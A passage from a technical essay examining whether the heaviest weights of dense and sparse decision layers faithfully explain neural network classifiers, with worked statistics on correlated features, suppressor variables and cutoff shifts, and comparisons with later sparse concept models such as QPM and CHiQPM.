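Wong and colleagues write that the top features of dense layers "consistently" fail to capture the full performance, but their standard Places-10 network is an exception. Its accuracy is 83.60% with only its top ten features and 83.30% with all of them. Ten features were therefore enough for normal accuracy, though the gap is too small to suggest that removing the others helped.

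The network still scores 81.20% without its top ten features, so its accuracy does not depend on them. The robust Places-10 network behaves similarly, scoring about 76% with either its heaviest features alone or the rest alone, and 80.20% with both. A list of top features can therefore pass the keep-only test and still give the false impression that the network has no other way of reaching its answers.

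The image and text tasks also differ in how many features the network keeps. Each image class has its own weights, so "the top ten" presumably means ten for each class, and a Places-10 network can still use up to 100 different features across its ten classes. A two-class classifier has in effect one set of weights, and the text classifiers kept only five features. The Places-10 result supports the ten lists taken together, but it doesn't show that the list for "volcano" alone accounts for how the network handles images of volcanoes.

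### Results for the sparse layers

The sparse layers mostly behave as a reader of a short feature list would expect. The sentiment classifier scores 90.37% with either its top five features or all of them, and 50.92% without the top five. The toxic-comment classifier scores 82.33% with its top five, 82.47% with all its features and 50.00% without the top five. On standard ImageNet, accuracy is 2.5 points lower with only the top features than with all of them, and falls to 10.84% when the top features are removed.

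The robust networks fit this pattern less well. On ImageNet, accuracy is 45.82% with only the sparse layer's top ten features, compared with 59.99% with all of them. On Places-10, the top ten features give nearly the full accuracy, but the network still reaches 40.20% without them, which is four times chance.

The sparse layers' success is partly a result of their design. Wong and colleagues report that comment classifiers can manage with fewer than ten features per class, so a list of five may cover most of what a sparse layer uses. That is a good reason to build such a model, but a feature list can also be accurate about a model that an engineer would rather not use. On standard Places-10, the sparse layer scores 77.40%, while the dense layer cut down to its top ten features scores 83.60%.

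The appendix has cases where sparsity wasn't enough. Three of its eighteen sparse layers fall to 50.00% when they keep only their top five features:

| Sparse comment classifier | All features | Top five only | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity, original model | 67.57 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Threats, less biased model | 68.96 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Identity hate, less biased model | 71.98 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

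All three were weak classifiers to begin with, and a shifted cutoff may also explain their results. But an engineer cannot assume that a short list of features is sufficient just because the layer is sparse.

### Accuracy and agreement

Wong and colleagues wanted to test how well a list of the heaviest features reflects the full model, but they measured the accuracy of the full and restricted models against the correct labels. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and make mistakes on different cases, so a more direct test would count how often the two models give the same answer.

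The accuracies do put limits on that number. If the full model is right on a share $a$ of cases and the restricted one on a share $b$, then

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

The upper limit holds because the two models disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong, which must happen on at least a fraction $|a-b|$ of the cases. The lower limit holds because both must be right on at least a fraction $a+b-1$ of them.

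The accuracies imply that the full dense sentiment classifier and the version that keeps only its top five features agree on at most 61.6% of sentences. The maximum is 72.0% for the toxicity classifier and 84.4% for standard ImageNet. Measuring agreement directly would therefore still show these failures, but it might not confirm the good results. On standard Places-10, the full network and the version that keeps only its top ten features could agree on anywhere from 66.9% to 99.7% of images. Agreement would be as low as 66.9% only if their errors fell on entirely different images, which is unlikely for two versions of one network, but the accuracies alone don't rule it out.

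The study also has no control for the removal test, such as removing five other features at random. The toxicity classifier's accuracy drops to 57.87% without its top five features, but if it dropped just as far without five random ones, the test would not show that the top five are especially important.

### Weights and individual predictions

The experiment ranked features by weight, so it kept the same ones for every case. If the features are standardised, the size of a weight equals the standard deviation of that feature's contribution over the training data, so it is a reasonable measure of overall importance. It can still mislead about a single sentence, where a feature with a small weight and an extreme value may contribute more than one with a large weight and an average value.

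Keeping the five largest contributions to each prediction, so that the list changes from sentence to sentence, might give better results, but the 2021 experiment didn't try this. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) comes closer for concept bottleneck models, which are networks that must base their predictions on features with human-readable names. It proposes measuring how concise an explanation is by counting the concepts that contribute to a decision, whereas an older measure counted the nonzero weights in the decision layer.

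Wong and colleagues concluded only that, in some cases, the heaviest features of a dense layer give a misleading picture of "global model behavior", though a reader might draw a broader conclusion from their table. The sentiment classifier is enough to show this. How often it happens is harder to say, because twelve of the eighteen networks in the appendix are comment classifiers built from just two models.

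### Similar tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies cover similar questions in other networks, but none of those described here repeats the 2021 experiment. The nearest comparison of dense and sparse networks is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The researchers trained language models in which most weights were zero, then pruned each model to find the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do a simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss. They were also necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers disabled them and left the rest of the network intact. But the researchers found the circuits by searching for a part that was sufficient for the task. Taking the heaviest weights involves no such search, so the success of the circuits is little evidence in favour of a list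 ranked by weight.

Other researchers have run removal tests with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of them active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) looks at tasks that a language model has to work out from examples in its prompt. On one task, using only examples that the intact model answered correctly, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing sets of nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. This control, which the 2021 study lacks, makes the claim of dependence much more convincing. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder.

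*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found almost the opposite in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the researchers picked features that responded strongly to particular names. Removing fifteen of these features at once lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. Its average margin in favour of the right name fell only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

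The average may hide part of the effect, since each feature mattered mainly when its own name was the answer. On those prompts, removing a single feature lowered the margin by 0.67, which is still a modest part of the usual margin. A feature can respond strongly to a name and contribute to the answer without being necessary to produce it. Together, the two autoencoder studies suggest that a removal test's result depends heavily on the task and on how one selects the features.

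*CI-CBM* (2026), a study of concept bottleneck models, compares a sparse decision layer with a dense one. In one image that the dense version classifies correctly, each of the top-ranked concepts contributes only slightly to the result, and the remaining concepts together contribute more. This is only one example, but a short list of top concepts would describe such a prediction badly.

The other study, *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), cut a model down to its 30 most effective concepts and compared this with letting the model learn which concepts to ignore. The cut-down version sometimes did well with the concepts used in training, but it did worst when the researchers switched to new concepts without retraining. Handling new concepts this way is harder than reproducing a model's existing predictions, so the result is only indirect evidence against short lists.

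### The reply that refusal letters are local

A defender of adverse action notices could say that none of this applies to the notices. A notice explains why one applicant fell short, and no lender claims that four reasons are enough to rebuild the credit model. The regulation requires lenders to list the factors that counted against the applicant, which may be quite different from those with the largest weights overall.

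This seems right as an answer to the 2021 figures. The experiment used global lists of deep features, and its worst results came from lists that named only five of 768 features. Credit models can be much smaller, and a few factors may dominate a refusal. In the Wells Fargo illustration, which had ten features, two factors accounted for 95% of one applicant's gap from the reference profile. Nobody could predict from the sentiment classifier's 53.10% how well a notice to that applicant would reflect the credit model's behavior.

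But a local list can fail in the same way. Take again the applicant who scores 3.0 points below average when the pass mark is 1.0 point below, and suppose the model uses 100 features. The four features that hurt him most contribute −0.2 each, or −0.8 in total, and the other 96 together contribute −2.2.

If he had average values for everything except the four named features, he would be 0.8 points below average and would get the loan. If he had average values for those four and kept his own values for the rest, he would be 2.2 points below average and the lender would still refuse him. The letter would correctly name the four largest contributions, but they would be neither sufficient nor necessary for the refusal, like the top five features of the sentiment classifier.

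So the reply works only if the lender uses the notice just to rank contributions. It doesn't justify saying that the four reasons explain the refusal, whether that means they would have caused it by themselves or that it would not have happened without them. Those stronger claims depend on how the contributions are spread in the individual case, which the lender has to check.

The reply also doesn't help an engineer who reads a network's heaviest weights to learn how it works, because that engineer is making a claim about the whole model. A lender would be making the same kind of claim if it counted the reasons in thousands of its notices and presented the most common ones as a description of its credit model.

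## Why the largest weights can fail to reproduce a dense model

Wong and colleagues measured how badly a short list can reproduce a dense decision layer, but they did not look into the causes. The layer only multiplies and adds, so simple arithmetic can show what might have gone wrong. Take a classifier with two classes that answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and split the score into the features on the list, $K$, and all the others:

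$$s(x) = b + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in K} w_j x_j}_{\text{kept part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \notin K} w_j x_j}_{\text{dropped part}}$$

The keep-only test runs the classifier on the constant $b$ and the kept part, and the removal test runs it on $b$ and the dropped part. An answer changes in the keep-only test whenever leaving out the dropped part moves the score across zero.

### Many small weights

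One feature with a small weight hardly affects the score, but hundreds of them together can affect it more than a few heavy ones. The effect is easiest to work out if the features are independent of each other and standardised, so that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each feature then adds the square of its weight to the variance of the score, and the correlation between the kept part and the full score is

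$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j \in K} w_j^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

If both scores also follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, they have the same sign, and so give the same answer, with probability

$$1 - \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

We can represent the two scores as directions separated by an angle whose cosine is $\rho$, and each case as an arrow pointing in a random direction. A score is positive when the arrow lies within 90° of that score's direction, so the two scores have different signs for a share of cases equal to the angle divided by 180°.

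Here are two invented layers, each with five heavy features:

| Weights | Kept share of squared weights | $\rho$ | Agreement, top five only | Agreement, without top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 3 and 763 of 1 | 45 of 808 | 0.24 | 58% | 92% |
| 5 of 3 and 20 of 0.3 | 45 of 46.8 | 0.98 | 94% | 56% |

The larger layer has 768 features, the same number as BERT. Each heavy feature adds nine times as much variance as a light one, but there are more than 150 light features for every heavy one, so the light ones together add far more. Reaching 90% agreement with the full layer requires keeping 691 features. This resembles the dense sentiment classifier, which did little better than chance using only its top five features and almost as well as usual without them.

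The agreement formula applies to two classes. With more than two, the model predicts the class with the highest score, so the choice between any two classes depends on the difference between their weights. Listing the largest weights separately for each class does not show these differences.

### Correlated features

Deep features in a real network are unlikely to be independent. Write $\sigma_{ij}$ for the covariance of features $i$ and $j$, $V_K$ and $V_D$ for the variances of the kept and dropped parts, and $C$ for the covariance between the two parts:

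$$V_K = \sum_{i,j \in K} w_i w_j \sigma_{ij}, \qquad C = \sum_{i \in K,\, j \notin K} w_i w_j \sigma_{ij}$$

$V_D$ is the same sum as $V_K$, taken over the dropped features. The correlation between the kept part and the full score becomes

$$\rho = \frac{V_K + C}{\sqrt{V_K\,(V_K + V_D + 2C)}}$$

Even weak correlations matter when there are hundreds of features. Suppose every pair of features in the larger layer has a correlation of 0.1. Then $V_K$ is 63, $V_D$ is about 58,900 and $C$ is about 1,140, so $\rho$ rises from 0.24 to 0.61. The top five features alone agree with the full layer in 71% of cases, up from 58%. They are more representative of the model but also less necessary to it, because the layer without them agrees with the full layer in 99% of cases.

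If the scores are Gaussian with mean zero, the agreement rates in the keep-only and removal tests always add up to

$$2 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the kept and dropped parts. With independent features the sum is 150%, as in both rows of the table. A positive correlation raises it and a negative one lowers it.

The toxicity classifier did badly both with only its top five features and without them. Its reported accuracies imply at most 72.0% agreement in the keep-only test and 74.5% in the removal test. These total less than 150%, so by the rule above, independent, centred Gaussian features cannot explain the result. The two parts of the score may have been negatively correlated, which happens when one cancels noise in the other, or the scores may not have been centred on the cutoff.

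### Redundancy

Features often correlate because they carry the same signal. If two features are exact copies, weights of 2 and 0 produce the same scores as weights of 1 and 1. If training settles on 1.1 and 0.9, with a constant of zero, the model gives the same answers with either feature alone as it does with both. Such redundancy could plausibly explain why the standard Places-10 network was more than 80% accurate with either its top ten features or only the rest.

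Copies can also push an important signal down the ranking. Suppose a model has ten copies of signal A, each with a weight of 0.4, and an independent feature B with a weight of 1, all standardised. Signal A moves the score four times as much as B, but B ranks first. Under the Gaussian assumption, B alone agrees with the full model in only 58% of cases, while the model without B agrees in 92%.

Some ways of fitting a model encourage such splitting. Wong and colleagues note that a penalty on squared weights tends to bring highly correlated features into a model together. An engineer can group the copies before ranking the features, as the Wells Fargo researchers did with measures of late payment. The removal test must also treat the copies as a group, because it can show that a model depends on signal A only if it removes all ten copies at once.

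### Suppressor variables

A model can also give a large weight to a feature that reveals nothing about the answer. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal of interest together with a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. Another picks up only the disturbance:

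$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

The best weights are 1 and −1, since subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ leaves only the signal. The weights are equal in magnitude, but $x_2$ by itself predicts nothing. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Suppose the signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier is right every time with both features, but only 58% of the time with $x_1$ alone and 50% with $x_2$ alone. Neither half works without the other, much as in the toxicity classifier. Nobody has shown that suppressors caused that result, but they would produce the negative correlation it seems to require.

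Haufe and colleagues add that the sign of a weight need not match the direction of the feature's relationship to the answer. Wong and colleagues found a possible example in the dense sentiment layer, where the second most prominent feature for detecting positive sentiment responds to words with a negative meaning.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived how popular explanation methods treat a suppressor in a two-feature classifier. Most of the methods they studied give it some importance, including the simplest removal test, which sets the feature's weight to zero. If the noise in the informative feature has a variance of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.8 with the suppressor, the best classifier is right about 97% of the time, and its accuracy falls to about 87% without the suppressor. An earlier benchmark,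 *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly when the data contained suppressors.

Wilming and colleagues count this as a fault because their definition requires an important feature to be statistically associated with the thing being predicted. I think whether it is a fault depends on what the reader wants to know. The classifier does depend on the suppressor, so an engineer studying the model should know about it. But the list would mislead a reader who takes it as a guide to what toxic comments look like, or to what makes borrowers default.

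*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that counterfactual explanations, too, may include suppressors, although changing a suppressor cannot affect the real-world outcome. An applicant who changed one as the explanation suggested might get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it.

Haufe and colleagues propose a remedy for linear models. Instead of reading the weights, one computes the covariance between each feature and the model's score:

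$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, s) = \sum_i \sigma_{ji} w_i$$

In the heartbeat example, this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the list no longer includes the suppressor, $x_2$. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, uses the method for this reason. The weights reliably indicate these covariances only if the features are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of brain recordings.

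But a list based on covariance can still fail the keep-only test. In the heartbeat example, it would include only $x_1$, which alone is right 58% of the time. Such a list identifies the features that carry the signal, but a model may need other features to extract it.

Suppression does not explain every case in which an explanation highlights something irrelevant. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in one version of the training data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. A watermark that is equally common on both animals does not help predict the class, but a network might use it to subtract the watermark's effect from the animal underneath. If suppression were the main cause, attribution methods should highlight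 the watermark much more in networks trained on the second version than in those trained on the third.

All five methods highlighted the watermark regardless of which data the network was trained on, and their results resembled those of a simple edge-detection filter. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while its link to the class in training explained at most 3%.

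Yet the networks did behave differently, as measured by the probability that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. For networks trained with the watermark as a clue, this probability was 0.92 on images like their training data and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. The attribution methods largely missed this difference. Because these methods worked on pixels, the study doesn't show how often suppressors are among the heaviest features of a decision layer.

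### Feature scale

Changing a feature's scale can move it up or down a list ranked by weight without changing any prediction. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a second, independent feature has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A change of one standard deviation in the second feature moves the score almost seven times as much as the same change in the first. If both are centred and Gaussian, the first feature alone matches the sign of the full score in only about 55% of cases. This failure comes entirely from the ranking, since ranking by standardised weight would have put the second feature first.

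Scale can also exaggerate suppression. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the class twice as much weight as the informative one, partly because the uninformative channel varies much less. If we standardise both channels, the informative one has the larger weight, about 1.8, but the uninformative one still has a weight of about 0.8.

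Standardising doesn't always give the informative features the largest weights. Suppose four channels record the signal and the same heartbeat as before, each with independent noise (standard deviation 0.5), while a fifth records only the heartbeat. The best classifier averages the four and subtracts the fifth, with weights of 0.25 for each of the four and −1 for the fifth. After standardising, the fifth channel's weight is still almost four times as large as any other, because that channel cancels the heartbeat in all four, so a list of only the top feature would contain this suppressor and none of the channels that record the signal.

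### Dropped averages and the cutoff

The agreement formula assumes that the scores stay centred on the cutoff. If the dropped features have averages other than zero, removing them shifts every score by the same amount:

$$\text{shift} = -\sum_{j \notin K} w_j \mu_j$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of feature $j$. Suppose the constant is −10, the kept features contribute 2 on average and the dropped ones 8. The full score is then 0 on average, but the kept features alone give an average of −8. If the kept part is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, only about 3 cases in 100,000 will get above zero. The classifier answers "no" to practically everything, however well the kept features separate the two classes.

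Standardised features average zero in the training data, so dropping them doesn't shift the average score there, but the constant can still make the reduced classifier miss toxic comments. If one training comment in ten is toxic, a logistic layer with no features would have a constant of $\ln(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2, and a layer with informative features usually has a lower one. In the full layer, scores vary enough for toxic comments to get above zero. If the combined contribution of the five kept features has a standard deviation of only 0.5, a comment would have to score more than four standard deviations above average for the classifier to call it toxic.

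In the extended results in Wong and colleagues, 30 of the 48 accuracies for comment classifiers with some of their features removed are exactly 50.00%, a sign that the classifier gives every comment the same answer.

Twelve of the 30 come from sparse layers without their top five features. Those layers may have had few or no weights left, in which case there is little to explain. For the other 18, a poorly placed cutoff seems to me the most likely cause. The sparse Places-10 layer without its top ten features may be a similar case, because its accuracy is exactly 10.00%, which is what a model would get by always predicting the same class when ten classes are equally common.

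This explanation is inferred from the accuracies, and the 2021 study did not test it. It also doesn't fully account for the sentiment classifier's results. The sparse sentiment layer scored 50.92% without its top five features, which is probably the share of sentences with the more common label. The dense layer scored 53.10% with only its top five, so it apparently did not give every sentence the same answer.

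### Refitting the constant and the weights

An engineer could find out whether the cutoff is to blame by running the keep-only test in three versions:

1. Keep the original constant and the original weights of the listed features.
2. Keep those weights but refit the constant.
3. Refit both the constant and the weights of the listed features.

The refitting should use a balanced sample separate from the test set. It should aim to reproduce the full model's answers rather than the correct labels.

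If changing only the constant restores agreement with the full model, the listed features already separated the cases roughly as the full model does, and the cutoff was in the wrong place. If the weights must change too, the features contain the necessary information, but their original weights worked only alongside the dropped features.

The five-channel example shows how large the second effect can be. A list of two features would contain the suppressor and one of the other four channels. If they keep their original weights of −1 and 0.25, most of the heartbeat remains and the classifier is right only 53% of the time. Refitting the constant doesn't help, because the scores are already centred. Refitting the weights makes them equal and opposite, and accuracy rises to 98%.

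If neither change helps, no linear combination of the listed features closely matches the model's answers. A nonlinear combination might, but the decision layer does not compute it.

If a classifier refitted on only the listed features imitates the original well, those features contain enough information to do so. But the refitted classifier is a new model, and the original may have relied on quite different features. This is a real possibility in a network with hundreds of correlated features, where five chosen at random might do nearly as well after refitting. The engineer should therefore refit several random sets of the same size and compare them with the list. If they do equally well, the high weights of the listed features were no reason to single them out.

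## Training models that use few features

Refitting a classifier on a few features produces a new model, which is a problem for an engineer who wanted to explain the old one. Wong and colleagues refit deliberately, replacing the dense decision layer with a sparse one so that a short list of features leaves out little of what the layer uses.

### The elastic net

The sparse layers come from a standard statistical method, the elastic net, which adds two penalties on the weights to the usual measure of error. For a numerical target $y$, $N$ training cases and standardised features, it picks the weights that minimise

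$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\Bigl(\alpha\sum_j |w_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j w_j^2\Bigr)$$

A classifier uses logistic loss instead of squared error. The number $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalties, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how that strength is divided between them.

For a feature that is uncorrelated with the others, the solution has a simple form. If $r_j$ is the covariance between the feature and the target, then

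$$w_j = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(r_j)\,\max(|r_j| - \lambda\alpha,\; 0)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

The penalty on absolute values subtracts a fixed amount, so it sets the weights of weak features to exactly zero. The penalty on squares only divides, so it shrinks every weight without reaching zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a feature with a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a covariance of 0.1 gets zero. With the squared penalty alone ($\alpha = 0$), the weights would be 0.36 and 0.07, and both features would stay in the model.

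The squared penalty matters when features are correlated. Two identical features can split a weight in any proportion without changing the sum of absolute values, but the sum of squares is smallest when they split it equally. The squared penalty therefore gives the problem a single solution, but it also keeps duplicate features in the model together, which makes the list of features longer. Wong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 in their timing experiments, so the penalty was almost entirely on absolute values.

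The formula implies that every weight is zero once $\lambda$ reaches the largest $|r_j|$ divided by $\alpha$. They started at that value and lowered $\lambda$ in 100 steps to a thousandth of it, beginning each fit from the previous solution. The result is a regularisation path, a series of layers that runs from one whose weights are all zero towards a dense one. Existing software was too slow for this at the scale of ImageNet, so they wrote their own solver, which computes the path for over a million images and 2,048 features in about six hours on one graphics card.

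To choose a layer from the path, they held out 10% of the training data and took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on that data was within 5% of the best. They describe the threshold as illustrative, and an engineer who cares more about accuracy can choose a layer further along the path.

### The cost in accuracy

On ImageNet, an accurate layer needs only about 20 features per class instead of 2,048. The layer chosen for the standard ImageNet network lowers accuracy by just under two percentage points. The loss is about one point for film-review sentiment and nearly six for the standard Places-10 network.

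Wong and colleagues also write that sparse comment classifiers generalise better than the dense versions. Among the layers they selected, only one of the twelve comment classifiers improved, a classifier of insulting comments that gained more than four points. The other eleven became less accurate, and the threat classifier in the less biased model lost 8.5 points. Choosing a layer using validation data doesn't limit how much accuracy it can lose on a test set, though a less sparse layer from the same path might have lost less.

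### Does sparsity help people?

To test whether people could predict a network's behavior, Wong and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task concerned one ImageNet class, which the workers were not told. They saw five deep features that the layer used for the class, each shown with its weight and a synthetic picture that strongly activates it. They then chose which of three photographs best matched these features. The right answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class.

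The workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With the sparse layer, they were still right 57.3% of the time when the correct photograph showed something from another class, so they were not just identifying the object.

The experiment used five features drawn at random from those with at least moderate weight, rather than the top five. The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average, so five of them covered a fair part of it, while five features of the dense layer may have covered very little. The 27-point gap may therefore have arisen because the dense list omitted more, because its features were harder to recognise, or both. The experiment also used a robust network, because synthetic pictures of a standard network's features are often hard to make out. The workers might have had more trouble with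 either layer of a standard network.

Wong and colleagues tested the sentiment classifier without human judges. They took a sentence classified as positive, picked a deep feature that one of its words raises, and replaced that word with one that lowers the feature. Changing "likable" to "irritating" in "something likable about the marquis" lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34. Swaps guided by the sparse layer changed the predicted sentiment 73.1% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the dense layer.

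Any competent classifier should react when "irritating" replaces "likable", so the difference between the layers is more informative than the 73.1% alone. Several of the dense layer's prominent features respond to a mixture of positive and negative words, so swapping words based on one of them often doesn't reverse the meaning. An engineer who relied on the sparse layer's labels would better predict the effect of changing the input.

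The test closest to real debugging concerned bias in a comment classifier. An earlier model had treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity, and its developers had trained a second model to correct this. In the second model's sparse layer, identity words made up 43% of the labels on features that count against toxicity, which suggests that the correction reversed the bias instead of removing it.

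Wong and colleagues then took toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly and added the word "christianity" to the end. The sparse model's prediction changed to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. The original dense model classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic, but this may overstate how often its prediction changed, since it may have classified some of them as non-toxic before the word was added.

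Both percentages also depend on how close the comments' scores were to the cutoff of 0.5. The paper's three examples start at 0.51 or 0.52 and fall by 0.03 to 0.06, a small change but enough to change the answer. Wong and colleagues also don't report what happens when the added word is neutral, such as "gardening". Adding a neutral word would have been the obvious way to check whether identity words have a special effect, as the labels suggest.

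A further experiment did include a control, a randomly chosen feature. Setting one deep feature to zero corrected 5,673 of the sparse robust network's misclassifications, about 26% of its mistakes. Workers who were shown a sample of these images said that the picture of the responsible feature matched the image 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the random feature. One feature is a good explanation for those mistakes because the error depends on it and people can usually see why the network responded.

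### What the sparse layer says about the original

A complete list of a sparse layer's features and weights is faithful to that layer, because nothing else affects its score. But an engineer may have wanted to understand the dense network, and the sparse layer is a different model built on the same features.

The dense and sparse layers could disagree often. Wong and colleagues fitted the sparse layers to the correct labels, not to the dense layers' answers, and they compared accuracies but did not count how often the answers matched. The accuracies imply that the dense and sparse sentiment classifiers agree on between 81.9% and 98.9% of sentences. For the standard ImageNet network, the range is 46.3% to 98.2%. The true figures are probably near the top of these ranges, since the layers share their inputs and task.

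Even if the two layers always gave the same answers, they could rely on different features. If ten features carry the same signal, the sparse layer may use one of them while the dense layer spreads its weight over all ten. The engineer would learn that the signal is useful for the task, but could wrongly conclude that the dense layer depends on that one feature. Removing the dense sentiment classifier's own five heaviest features barely hurts its performance, so removing the sparse layer's top five may also make little difference. Wong and colleagues ran the keep-only and removal tests on each layer using only that layer's own top features. Running them on the dense layer with the sparse layer's features would show whether it depends on those features too.

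They do suggest that the path might help rank features in the original network, on the grounds that features which enter it early are more useful for accuracy. In their examples, the early features also look more closely related to the class. But neither usefulness for the task nor a sensible appearance measures a feature's influence on the dense layer's score, and a fault that the dense layer has learned may not look sensible at all.

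The bias experiment is a better example of how to use a sparse layer. The sparse list raised a suspicion about identity words, and a test on the original supported it. The original's heaviest features would have been less likely to raise that suspicion, because identity words were less prominent among them. An engineer who uses the sparse list to form hypotheses and then tests them on the original doesn't need to assume that the two layers work alike.

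If the sparse layer replaces the dense one in use, the problem disappears, and the engineer accepts any loss of accuracy. The deep features are still hard to interpret. Knowing that a class depends on features 7, 112 and 1,630 is not much help until someone can say what those features respond to, and the labels for those features are themselves approximate explanations.

### Image classifiers with five features per class

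Twenty features per class is still a lot for a person to keep in mind. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) reports that limiting the 2021 method to five features per class gives 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for a dense network. This is probably because the method leaves the deep features unchanged, and the network learned them for a layer that could combine thousands of them.

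A group at Leibniz University Hannover has worked on a way round this. It selects a few features, fixes which classes use them, and then continues to train the rest of the network so that the features adapt to their new role. The group's first version, SLDD-Model, allowed any weights. In a second, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Q-SENN*, limited the relation between a feature and a class to positive, negative or neutral. QPM goes further and gives each class exactly five features, all with a weight of one. The score for class $c$ is then just the sum of the features in its set $S_c$:

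$$s_c(x) = \sum_{j \in S_c} f_j(x)$$

To choose the sets, QPM solves an optimisation problem over all classes at once:

$$\max \;\sum_{c,j} a_{cj}\,w_{cj}\,s_j \;-\; \sum_{j,k} R_{jk}\,s_j s_k \;+\; \sum_j \ell_j s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the model keeps feature $j$, and $w_{cj}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. The first sum rewards features that correlate with their classes ($a_{cj}$), the second penalises keeping features that resemble each other ($R_{jk}$), and the third favours features that respond to a small part of the image ($\ell_j$). The model keeps 50 features in all, and no two classes may have the same five features.

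Equal weights also make it easy to see what separates two classes. In one QPM, "Rottweiler" and "Doberman" share four features and differ only in one that responds to the head. The shared features cancel, so the model's choice between the two breeds depends on the head. As expected, the model can confuse them when something in the photograph hides the dog's head.

Such closely matched pairs are rare in QPM. Its successor, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), added a constraint so that each class has, on average, one other class that differs from it by a single feature. It also changed the training so that features respond more distinctly. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classifies correctly. All the models use ResNet-50 networks. The birds belong to 200 species, and the cars to 196 types.

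| Model | Features per class | Features in total (ImageNet) | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| 2021 method held to five | 5 | 1,627 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 58.0 |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 50 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 50 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 50 | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

Using only five features per class now lowers accuracy on these tasks by about one percentage point or less. That weakens the usual case for keeping a dense layer and explaining it with a partial list of features. But the improvement comes from retraining the features, so these models differ more from the dense network than the 2021 sparse layers did. Their feature lists are therefore poor evidence about the dense network, although they explain the new model completely.

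A short, complete list of features can also be useless. If a network already has a feature that detects volcanoes, a sparse layer can identify volcanoes with that feature alone, and the explanation is then only that the image looks like a volcano. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that the 2021 method, used with a newer set of published weights for ResNet-50, reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with an average of only 1.1 features per class. They limit the total to 50 features partly for this reason. With 1,000 classes and five features per class, each feature must then serve 100 classes on average.

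A feature that serves 100 classes is unlikely to have one meaning. Norrenbrock and colleagues give an example from the bird data, where a single feature separates the bronzed cowbird, which has a red eye, from the shiny cowbird, which does not. Between these two species, the feature rises by almost four times its average value when the red eye is visible. Across all 200 species it is much less sensitive to red eyes, because in other birds it responds to other things. So even though the list of features is exact, the label "red eye", which is accurate for comparing the two cowbirds, is misleading as a general description of the feature.

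### Concept models held to five concepts

Concept bottleneck models replace unlabelled features with named concepts, such as "red beak". Many have hundreds of concepts and a dense final layer, and users see the five concepts that contribute most. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) tested whether those five are enough.

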